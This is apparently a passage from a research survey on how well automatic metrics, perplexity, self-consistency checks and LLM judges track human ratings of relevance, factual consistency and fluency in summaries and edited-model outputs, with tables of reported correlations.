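Overlap scores measure shared vocabulary, which is more closely related to topicality than to factual consistency, so they should match human ratings of topicality more closely. Summarization studies rarely measure topicality, however. They usually measure relevance, which is how well a summary selects the source's important content. A summary that reports only minor details can be on topic and still have low relevance.

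Across individual summaries in SummEval, the Spearman correlation with relevance is 0.23 for ROUGE-L and 0.38 for BERTScore, two to four times their correlations with consistency. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) reports a sharper contrast for summaries of long documents. Three annotators rated 408 summaries, half of arXiv papers and half of US government reports (GovReport).

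| Score (Pearson) | Relevance, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Consistency, arXiv | Consistency, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

None of the overlap scores' correlations with the consistency ratings differs significantly from zero. SummaC, which scores entailment sentence by sentence, reached correlations of 0.32 and 0.39 with the same ratings, so a score can partly predict them. An entailment model applied to whole texts did no better than ROUGE.

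However, these relevance ratings favor ROUGE, because the annotators judged how many of the human-written summary's main ideas each generated summary contained, and ROUGE compares the same two texts. SummEval is a fairer test because its raters judged relevance to the source, and its correlations are smaller.

Koh and colleagues also tested systems that received only the source sentences that overlapped most with the human-written summary. This would be cheating in normal use, but it shows the effect of maximizing ROUGE. These systems wrote more relevant summaries than systems given the start of the document, but the summaries were often less consistent with the source.

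Overlap scores don't always correlate better with relevance than with consistency. In Kryściński and colleagues' study, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.07 with relevance and 0.08 with consistency. In FREDSum, ROUGE-L and BERTScore correlated at 0.69 with informativeness, only slightly above the 0.64 for faithfulness. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) lists system-level Kendall correlations for SummEval. ROUGE-1's correlation is higher with consistency (0.53) than with relevance (0.41), while BERTScore's is 0.04 with consistency and 0.43 with relevance.

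*Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020) measured something closer to topicality than to factual consistency. A doctor rated 500 generated summaries of medical evidence, 100 from each of five systems, for how well they stayed on the topic in the title of the original review. Each system got the top rating for 93 to 98 of its summaries. The ratings varied so little that no score, however good, could show much correlation with them.

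Factual accuracy varied far more between systems than ROUGE-L scores did. The doctor found at least moderate agreement with the human-written conclusions in only 34 to 54 summaries per system, while average ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.268. Across all 500 summaries, ROUGE-L had no significant relationship with the accuracy ratings, even though both were based on comparisons with the same human-written conclusions. The reported p-value of about 0.18 implies a correlation of roughly 0.06. The accuracy ratings are themselves uncertain, because a second doctor's ratings of a small random subset hardly agreed with the first doctor's (weighted kappa of 0.04).

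## Probability as a sign of factual consistency

The token probabilities behind perplexity can also help detect factual errors, though how well they do so depends on which model supplies them and what text it is given. A passage's probability on its own is a poor sign of accuracy, but its probability given a source text follows human judgments more closely than most overlap scores do, at least for summaries that keep much of the article's wording. Probabilities from the model that wrote the text can also help identify false statements, because a model is often less certain of its next word when it lacks the relevant facts.

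### Why a false passage can be more predictable than a true one

A language model gives high probability to what people often write, and a common statement can be false in a particular case. If a man is a citizen of Tuvalu, a model will probably still assign a higher probability to "He is a citizen of France" than to "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". SLOR's correction for rare words can make the two scores equal, but equal scores don't show which sentence is false.

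*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in summarization. A model that has often seen the phrase "green leaves" may use it to summarize an article about red maple leaves. The model's training makes the phrase probable, even though nothing in the article supports it.

Probabilities computed without the article also can't show whether a summary matches it. In *DiffScore*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared real summaries with fluent but irrelevant ones. Without the article, the average log-probability per token was −3.41 for real summaries and −3.42 for irrelevant ones.

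### Probability given the source

The obvious remedy is to let the model read the source first. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, do this with BART, a model that reads one text and predicts another. For a source $s$ and a summary $y$ of $N$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s)$$

This score is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, except that each probability also depends on the source. The generated summary can be either the text being predicted or the text the prediction is based on. Predicting it from the source is meant to measure factual consistency, while predicting a human-written summary from it measures how much of the important content it covers.

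The probability a model gives a word when it has the source still depends partly on the probability it would give without the source. Suppose a travel leaflet puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Without the leaflet, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.002. With it, the model gives "Paris" 0.4 and "Rome" 0.5. The two words now score almost the same, although the leaflet supports "Rome" and contradicts "Paris". The change in probability separates them much better, since "Rome" rose by 0.498 and "Paris" fell by 0.5.

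Xie and colleagues built their metric, CoCo, on this change. It has four steps:

1. A program picks out the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs. Words like "the" are easy to predict and would otherwise dominate the average.
2. It masks the parts of the source that relate to those words. The mask can cover single tokens, runs of five tokens, whole sentences or the entire document.
3. BART predicts the summary twice, once from the full source $X$ and once from the masked source $X'$.
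4. The program averages the difference in probability over the set of key words, $Y'$:

$$\mathrm{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|}\sum_{y_t \in Y'}\left[p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid X', y_{<t})\right]$$

Xie and colleagues mask the source instead of removing it because BART was never trained on an empty source and would assign almost every word a probability near zero if given one.

In one example from the CoCo paper, an article reports that Tiger Woods practiced at Augusta on Monday. The summary begins "The American completed 11 holes". "Monday" has a CoCo value of 0.63 and "Augusta" has 0.41, but "American" has only 0.03, because the article doesn't give his nationality. The low value correctly marks a detail that is missing from the source, but it doesn't show that the detail is false, since Woods is American.

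CoCo can also give a low value to a detail that the source states, because it measures how much a word depends on the source, which is not quite the same as whether the source supports it. If the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9 with the relevant sentence masked, unmasking that sentence can raise the probability by at most 0.1.

### How CoCo and its relatives compare with overlap scores

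Xie and colleagues tested CoCo on the CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries from the QAGS study and on 1,200 summaries from SummEval. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of consistency.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, human-written summary | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore, human-written summary | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-2, best-matching source sentences | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
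| BERTScore, best-matching source sentences | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| QAGS | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| CoCo, whole document masked | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| CoCo, sentences masked | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

CoCo has the highest correlation on all three sets. It beats the usual overlap scores by a wide margin, but its lead over overlap with the best-matching source sentences is much smaller, so part of the improvement comes from using the source. The lead over QAGS is less certain because QAGS reached 0.55 on the same CNN/DailyMail summaries in its original paper, against 0.31 in this rerun.

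Plain BARTScore, which subtracts nothing, did better than CoCo on the CNN/DailyMail summaries. After fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, its correlation was 0.74 on those summaries and 0.18 on XSum. BARTScore's lead of 0.15 on CNN/DailyMail is too large to attribute to chance, but CoCo's lead of 0.06 on XSum could be due to chance. The two metrics differ in several ways besides the subtraction, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

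BARTScore also did well at choosing the correct one of two summaries of the same sentence. Across 373 such pairs, the fine-tuned version chose correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people, 71.3% for BERTScore and 63.0% for ROUGE-2. Without fine-tuning, BARTScore chose correctly 68.4% of the time.

Newer versions haven't solved the problem with XSum. Lai and colleagues replaced BART with LLaDA, a diffusion language model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. A left-to-right model has little context for the first words of a summary, which makes the probabilities of those words less informative. The table shows their results for several scores. GPTScore uses an ordinary language model, here GPT-2 Large, and G-Eval asks GPT-4 for a rating.

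| Score | CNN/DailyMail (Pearson) | XSum (Pearson) | SummEval (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| DiffScore, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| G-Eval | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

GPT-2 Large, the usual reference model for generative perplexity, measures factual consistency fairly well on CNN/DailyMail when given the article. DiffScore's clearest gain over BARTScore is on SummEval, but the gain may not come from using context from both directions, because DiffScore's model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as BART.

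No score in either table has a correlation above 0.25 on XSum. BART generated these XSum summaries, so a BART-based score might give high probability to the errors BART makes. If this were the main reason for the low correlations, other scoring models should do better, but CoCo's correlation fell from 0.24 to between 0.18 and 0.22 when Xie and colleagues tried BERT, T5 and PEGASUS. Another possible reason is that XSum summaries copy less from their sources than CNN/DailyMail summaries do. Copied words are easy to predict from the source and usually correct, whereas an accurate paraphrase can be hard to predict.

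Lai and colleagues also tested the subtraction directly, using the difference between the log-probabilities with and without the source:

| Summary | Without source | With source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.41 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| Fluent but irrelevant | −3.42 | −3.30 | 0.11 |
| Relevant but not fluent | −4.61 | −2.84 | 1.77 |

With the source alone, the clumsy but relevant summaries score not much better than the irrelevant ones. The difference removes most of the penalty for clumsy writing, which is good evidence that it measures relevance. However, a summary of the right article with one wrong name is a much harder case, and this experiment didn't include any such summaries.

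### The generator's own confidence

A model's word probabilities may give some indication of whether a passage it wrote is true, even when no source text is available. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model can give "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the model generates is probably wrong.

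To test the idea, they had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% had minor errors and 40% had major ones. Two annotators labeled 201 of the sentences and agreed well on which were accurate, with a kappa of 0.75. A passage's error score is the average of its sentences' scores.

The simplest measure of confidence is the average negative log-probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Another uses only the least likely token in each sentence. Because users can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, Manakul and colleagues also developed SelfCheckGPT, which needs only text. It samples 20 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and checks whether they agree with the original passage. Facts the model has learned should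 recur across the samples, whereas invented details should vary.

Each version checks agreement differently. For each original sentence, the BERTScore version finds the closest sentence in each new passage. The unigram version counts words across all the passages and finds the rarest word in each original sentence. Of the other two versions in the table, one uses an entailment model to detect contradictions, and the other prompts a language model to judge whether each new passage supports the sentence.

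| Method | Pearson correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, average over tokens | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, least likely token | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-30B, average over tokens | 0.22 |
| LLaMA-30B, least likely token | −0.23 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 0.78 |

The LLaMA rows, which are the closest to ordinary perplexity under a reference model, are by far the weakest. When the score uses only the least likely token, the correlation has the wrong sign. Accurate passages may contain more rare names and dates, to which an outside model would assign low probability. Manakul and colleagues suggest instead that models differ in style, so LLaMA can assign low probability even to common words in GPT-3's prose.

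GPT-3's own perplexity contains information about errors, but its correlation of 0.57 is partly due to the passages' wide range of accuracy. GPT-3 had invented 32 of the passages entirely. When Manakul and colleagues left those out and looked for sentences with major errors in the rest, average precision was 0.39 for GPT-3's perplexity, 0.30 for guessing, and 0.53 for the best SelfCheckGPT version.

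The method of comparison mattered more than the choice of comparison text. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the language-model version to 0.86 but left the BERTScore version almost unchanged, at 0.59. BERTScore captured little of the factual information in the article.

A model can also assign high probability to a false claim. If it has learned a common misconception, it may repeat the error in all 20 samples, and neither its probabilities nor SelfCheckGPT would flag it. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit misconceptions. When Valjakka and colleagues tested three small models on it, 31% of the answers contained factual errors.

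Later comparisons suggest that no confidence measure works everywhere. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, including perplexity and SelfCheckGPT, on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to summarization and computer code. Detector performance depended on both the task and the model generating the text. Access to a model's probabilities or internal activity raised the best achievable results but didn't reliably improve detection. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, so the study measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

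### Lower perplexity for correct answers

In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that, over four rounds of selection, a model's explanations of its answer choices mostly had lower perplexity when the choices were correct. Their system writes several candidate answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. A selector then picks one and explains its choice. If the explanation has high perplexity under the model that wrote it, the selector is prompted to reconsider.

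The practical benefit was small. On 500 questions, repeated selection gave 147 correct answers without perplexity and 150 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The result also concerns short explanations of a choice between candidates, so it doesn't show that perplexity can find a wrong date in a biography.

### A proof that low perplexity can hide an error

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that confidence in one place guarantees errors elsewhere that perplexity barely registers. Their proof concerns a simple task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. It makes the following assumptions:

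- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, with "compact" position embeddings. These are the numbers that encode each token's place in the text, and "compact" means roughly that they stay within fixed bounds. Most common designs qualify, whatever the model's size.
- The model always outputs its most likely token, and no probability falls below some tiny fixed value.
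- There is an infinite string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1/2.

Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large $N$, the model miscopies some string of $N$ bits even though the logarithm of that string's perplexity is below $-\ln(1-\gamma)+\epsilon$. If the model is completely certain of the first string, the perplexity of these miscopied strings approaches 1, the lowest possible value.

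The proof starts from an earlier theorem that such a transformer's output changes very little when a small enough fraction of its input changes. If a string that the model copies correctly is long enough, flipping one bit changes so little of the input that the model still outputs the original string. Its copy of the new string therefore has one wrong bit. In the correct copy, the model assigns one bit a low probability, but perplexity averages this over all $N$ bits.

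Suppose the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.01 and every other correct bit 0.99. The correct copy then has a perplexity of 1.60 for 10 bits, 1.06 for 100 and 1.015 for 1,000. The original string, which the model copies without error, has a perplexity of 1.010.

Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of correctly copying the one ending in 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

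They also show that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. The logarithm of its perplexity on the correct answers is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a higher perplexity (2.01) than one that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 (1.69), because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In an experiment where models judged whether a string has an odd number of ones, lower perplexity went with better performance on strings of the lengths used in training (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so models with lower perplexity tended to perform worse.

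The theorem has little bearing on ordinary passages. It proves that misleading strings exist but not that they are common, so it is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that correct answers usually have lower perplexity. The theorem also covers long strings of bits rather than factual claims, and it uses the tested model's perplexity on the correct answer rather than a separate reference model's perplexity on generated text. The guarantee weakens with random sampling, because the model must then be confident enough to copy the whole original string without error, and the string must be long enough for the flipped bit to make almost no difference.

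The effect of averaging carries over to ordinary text, where a single wrong name hardly changes the perplexity of a long article. Using the least likely token instead would avoid the averaging and reveal the flipped bit in the correct copy. But it would reveal nothing unusual in the model's own wrong copy, because the model gave every bit a high probability.

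## All the proxies tested on the same passages

Most of the studies so far tested one or two kinds of score, each on its own texts, so their correlations are hard to compare. Rosati and colleagues compared perplexity, n-gram entropy, the reference score, ROUGE and BERTScore with a single set of human ratings. ROUGE and BERTScore correlated moderately with factual consistency, while the reference score had almost no correlation with it. Passages with higher entropy got lower ratings for naturalness, contrary to the usual assumption in editing papers.

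### Twelve edits and 72 passages

Model editing changes a fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Rosati and colleagues took 12 false facts from the set Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. Each fact came with two prompts. For example, if the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the main prompt asks for an article about the tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The related prompt asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, because moving the tower should affect the park too.

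For each of twelve edits, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered two prompts, once before editing and once after a ROME edit. The researchers also wrote their own answers as if the new fact were true, using a list of the relevant true facts. With three sources (the unedited model, the edited model and the researchers), this gave 72 passages.

Eight computer science graduate students volunteered as raters and were split into two groups of four. Each student read nine pairs of passages, three from each source, and answered nine questions about each pair on a seven-point scale, producing 648 ratings. All four students in a group read the same pairs, so the ratings cover at most 18 of the 36 pairs. The researchers replaced some surveys that were poor or agreed very little with the others, so the published agreement may be a little too high.

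Most questions about consistency covered one passage, but topicality and naturalness each had a single question that covered both. A student who found one passage natural and the other clumsy therefore had to give one answer for the pair, whereas automatic metrics score each passage separately.

The raters gave the human-written passages the highest average score on every quality. ROME's passages scored higher than the unedited model's only on edit consistency and topicality. One ROME passage described the composer Benedetto Marcello as a jazz musician whose parents were called Antonino and Teresa Jazz.

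### The correlations

The table shows the paper's Spearman correlations. An asterisk marks results the paper reports as statistically significant (p < 0.05). The cap is a rough estimate of the highest correlation any score could reach. This estimate assumes that alpha is the reliability of one rater and that each rating is an average over four raters.

| Quality | Raters' alpha | Cap | Score | Correlation |
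|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | 0.55 | 0.91 | Entailment model | 0.68* |
| Factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.72 | Reference score | 0.06 |
| Factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.72 | ROUGE-1 | 0.46* |
| Factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.72 | BERTScore | 0.41 |
| Internal consistency | −0.02 | 0 | ROUGE-1 | 0.37* |
| Topicality | 0.09 | 0.53 | ROUGE-1 | 0.30 |
| Topicality | 0.09 | 0.53 | BERTScore | 0.37 |
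| Naturalness | 0.21 | 0.72 | N-gram entropy | −0.57* |

Rosati and colleagues also computed perplexity under GPT-2 XL as a measure of naturalness, but they don't report its correlation with the ratings. They say only that most of the simple scores had no strong or significant correlation.

These correlations are imprecise because the study is small. If the correlation for naturalness was computed from 18 pairs, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.8 to −0.1. Factual consistency was rated for each passage, so its correlations may use as many as 36 data points. With 36, the intervals would be about −0.3 to 0.4 for the reference score and 0.2 to 0.7 for ROUGE. These overlap, so the study doesn't firmly establish that ROUGE is the better of the two.

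ROUGE's correlation of 0.37 with internal consistency is probably spurious. The raters agreed on internal consistency no more than would be expected by chance, so their ratings didn't reflect a shared judgment that ROUGE could predict. The researchers also tested at least a dozen combinations of score and quality, and at a 5% threshold, about one test in twenty will appear significant when there is no real correlation. The correlation could also appear if ROUGE and the ratings both differ between human and machine passages for unrelated reasons.

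### The reference score was built for another purpose

This survey defines factual consistency as whether the old facts still hold. The reference score measures this poorly, as the correlation of 0.06 shows. Meng and colleagues designed the score to detect the new fact.

A score that detected the new fact perfectly could still fail this test, because a successful edit can add the new fact while damaging old ones that the unedited model keeps. In their larger automatic evaluation, Rosati and colleagues found no significant correlation between edit consistency and factual consistency, so a score that correlates with one need not correlate with the other.

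Edit consistency would be a fairer test of the reference score. Raters also agreed on it most, so a real relationship would be easier to see, but the paper doesn't report how edit consistency correlates with the reference score. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the reference score is a weak indicator of whether old facts are preserved, but not that it fails to detect new ones.

### Why entropy has the wrong sign

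The students' instructions included an example of unnatural text that repeated "Eiffel Tower" six times and then ran words together, so they can't have mistaken repetition for a virtue. If entropy mainly reflected repetition, it should have correlated positively with their ratings.

The paper's larger comparison of editing methods does show a positive relationship. It covers 300 edits, rated by a model trained to imitate the survey. The table gives the averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes, and MEMIT is related to ROME.

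| Method | Naturalness | Entropy (bits) | Factual consistency, main passage | ROUGE-1 with known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.9 | 8.22 | 3.5 | 0.034 |
| IKE | 6.8 | 8.04 | 3.4 | 0.042 |
| MEND | 6.8 | 8.21 | 3.4 | 0.035 |
| ROME | 6.2 | 8.14 | 1.9 | 0.037 |
| MEMIT | 6.2 | 8.15 | 2.0 | 0.037 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.8 | 7.97 | 2.1 | 0.040 |

Across these six averages, entropy has a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with naturalness, and ROUGE has a correlation of −0.35 with factual consistency. Both have the opposite sign from the human study. ROUGE is lowest for the unedited model, whose main passages the trained rater scores as the most consistent. Six averages are too few to establish either relationship, and the trained rater also makes errors, but if entropy and ROUGE measured these qualities well, their correlations should not change sign between studies.

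Passage length could explain both reversals. As a passage gets longer, entropy can rise, while ROUGE's $F_1$ against a short fact falls. If length drives both scores, they should move in opposite directions. Across all 24 combinations of the paper's four models and six methods, average entropy and average ROUGE have a Pearson correlation of −0.97.

The size of the scores also fits this explanation. An entropy of 8.22 bits requires about 300 different n-grams, so the unedited model's passages must average roughly 300 words or more. A 300-word passage that contains a six-word fact in full can have a ROUGE-1 of at most 0.04, and the reported average is 0.034. For the fine-tuned version of plain Llama-2-7B, entropy is 7.01, which corresponds to about 130 n-grams. This raises the limit to 0.09, and the reported average is 0.070.

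The human-written passages were probably much shorter. The paper includes one pair of them, about the musician Olu Dara and one of his albums, with 82 and 45 words. Their word entropy can't exceed 6.3 and 5.4 bits, even if no word repeats. If the others were similarly short, the human-written passages had both the highest ratings for naturalness and the lowest entropy.

A few numbers show how this could reverse the correlation. Only the ratings are invented.

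| Source | Entropy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Unedited model | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| After a ROME edit | 8.1 | 4.5 |

Entropy ranks the unedited model above the edited one, as the raters do. But the correlation between entropy and the ratings across all three sources is −0.84, because the short human passages affect it more than the small difference between the two models does.

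The same short passages could have produced ROUGE's positive correlation with factual consistency. They would score higher against each fact because they contain fewer other words, and the raters also found them the most consistent. ROUGE could then reach a correlation of 0.46 without measuring whether any statement was false. Alternatively, the human writers may have repeated the wording of the true facts in front of them, in which case ROUGE would have measured something relevant to accuracy.

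Length remains a hypothesis until someone counts the words in the rated passages. Two simple tests would be to calculate the correlations separately for each source, or to use a partial correlation that controls for length. *BenGER* (2026) uses partial correlations on answers to German legal problems. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with human grades on 45 solutions, and controlling for length weakened the correlation but did not remove it. The graders used the same model solution that ROUGE used as its reference, so some correlation was to be expected.

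### Entailment models and trained raters

Of the simple automatic scores, the one from an entailment model correlated most strongly with the survey ratings, at 0.68 for edit consistency. The model took a passage and the new fact as input, and the score was its entailment output minus its contradiction output. Unlike an overlap score, this score penalizes a contradiction even when the passage shares most of the new fact's words.

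Rosati and colleagues also tested several models on the supports/contradicts/neutral task. Four of the researchers had labeled 726 pairs of passage and claim for it. Always answering "supports" would be right 41% of the time.

DeBERTaV3, a language model that the researchers trained to predict the labels and survey ratings, was the strongest model in this comparison. For the labels, they trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The survey's 648 ratings were too few to train on, so the researchers had GPT-4 produce 7,164 artificial ratings of other passages. They trained a separate DeBERTa model for each survey question on these and half of the human ratings, and tested the models on the other half.

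| Method | Survey, Spearman | Survey, alpha | Labels, accuracy | Labels, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 54% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 69% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with eight examples | 0.37 | 0.49 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Entailment model, no extra training | | | 65% | 0.53 |
| Trained DeBERTa | 0.56 | 0.62 | 85% | 0.80 |

The ready-made entailment model did better than GPT-3.5 and came close to GPT-4. Training made a large difference on both tasks. DeBERTa trained without human ratings had an alpha of only 0.45 on the survey. The paper also gives 0.62 for a version trained on all the human ratings, so it is unclear how well the trained model would do on new passages.

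The survey average hides large differences between questions:

| Quality | Trained DeBERTa, Spearman | Trained DeBERTa, alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Topicality | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Internal consistency | 0.34 | 0.12 |

For factual consistency, the trained rater and ROUGE have the same correlation with human ratings, though the comparison is rough because the trained rater was tested against only half of those ratings. The trained rater's clearest advantage is on topicality, where ROUGE's correlation was 0.30 and BERTScore's was 0.37. This makes sense because a model that reads the whole passage can detect when the text drifts to another subject.

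For naturalness, entropy has a stronger correlation with human ratings (−0.57) than the trained rater (0.42), a model trained specifically for the task. Reversing the entropy score would not make it a better measure than that model, because the reversed score would be highest for one word repeated forever. The result suggests that something other than fluency, such as length, strengthened entropy's correlation.

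### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a general language model to rate a passage without training it on human ratings. For example, *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) uses Prometheus-v2, a model built for judging, to rate the fluency of stories on a five-point scale. In principle, such judges can rate fluency and factual consistency separately, because the prompt names the quality to be rated.

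The highest agreement comes from *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), in which human raters and a judge scored 100 outputs with the same instructions. The Spearman correlation was 0.86 for factuality and 0.75 for fluency. In the 2024 survey, the trained DeBERTa reached only 0.46 for factual consistency and 0.42 for naturalness. The model editing paper's Pearson correlation for fluency was higher than its Spearman correlation, at 0.86, although the average rating was already 4.3. A few badly broken outputs may account for much of that correlation, since Pearson's $r$ gives extreme values more weight.

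*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a very different result for fluency. It compared two judges with the median expert rating on 320 summaries from SummEval:

| Quality | Gemma-3, alpha | Qwen-3.5, alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

Alpha can be negative even when a judge puts the summaries in the same order as the experts, because alpha also falls when the judge is stricter than they are. Suppose experts rate five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The correlation is 1, but alpha is about −0.10, because the constant one-point difference is large compared with the spread of the ratings. SummEval's experts found nearly all the summaries fluent, so this effect could be strong.

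The judges may have been stricter because their instructions required text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lowercase. Crowdworkers' fluency ratings had an alpha of −0.39 with the experts', so people without training also had difficulty matching the experts. Correlations are the relevant measure for a researcher who only wants to rank systems, but using a fixed cutoff, such as 4 out of 5, also requires the judge's ratings to be at the same level as the experts'.

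Judges can also apply a different standard of relevance than people do. Macocco and colleagues found sufficient agreement between people and a judge on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instruction. In 176 cases, people saw only a weak relation between the text and the instruction, while the judge saw a strong one. Many of these texts elaborated on the prompt. Given the instruction "Explain a belief", for example, a model defined belief. The judge accepted this as relevant, but people did not. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, agreement was close to that for fluency.

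Asking a language model for several ratings at once can make them almost identical. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 rated the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of SummEval summaries in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency ratings had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human ratings. A consistency rating obtained this way therefore provides little separate information about factual accuracy. Asking about each quality in its own prompt avoids the problem but takes more computation.

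A language model judge can agree with an automatic score more often than people do, so its agreement is a poor substitute for checking the score against people. In a survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues, people chose the rewritten text with the highest combined score 48.7% of the time. Five language models given the same survey chose it 51.9% of the time on average, and GPT-4o mini chose it 61.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini also matched the majority human choice more often than the other four models did, in 62% of cases.

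A judge can also be biased against word overlap. In *BenGER*, the judge gave solutions with high overlap less credit than human graders did, and its score minus the human grade had a correlation of −0.44 with ROUGE.

Repeating a judgment doesn't solve these problems, because a judge that always rewards the longer passage would give the same answer every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) recommends checking both whether a judge repeats its answers and whether it agrees with people.

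### Judges favor predictable text

Language-model judges tend to rate low-perplexity text higher, so they share some of perplexity's errors. Stureborg and colleagues grouped SummEval summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group under GPT-3.

| Rating | Fluency, GPT-4 | Fluency, experts | Consistency, GPT-4 | Consistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 7.66 | 7.05 | 7.47 |
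| 2 | 7.45 | 7.71 | 7.61 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 7.92 | 6.96 | 7.46 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 6.48 | 6.96 | 6.83 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 6.01 | 6.39 | 6.06 | 6.43 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, so part of GPT-4's preference is justified. Between fluency ratings of 2 and 5, average perplexity falls by nearly the same amount for GPT-4 (1.44) and the experts (1.32). The gap is wider for consistency (1.55 and 0.99) and widest for coherence (2.81 and 0.44). Some of the gap may arise because GPT-4 was stricter about consistency, which would leave a smaller, more select group with the top rating.

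The perplexity of the source articles provides clearer evidence of bias. An article's predictability shouldn't affect the rating of its summary, and the experts' ratings showed no such relationship. But articles whose summaries GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 6.51, compared with 8.32 for those whose summaries it rated 2.

This preference may explain why judges favor their own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge that gives its own answers higher scores may have written better answers, so a test of bias needs an independent measure of quality. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used human choices between pairs of chatbot answers as that measure. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

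They then sorted pairs of answers by how much their perplexity differed under each judge. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so this part covers open models. Most of these judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most, the preference was about as strong when the judge had written neither answer, which suggests that how predictable the text is to the judge matters more than who wrote it.

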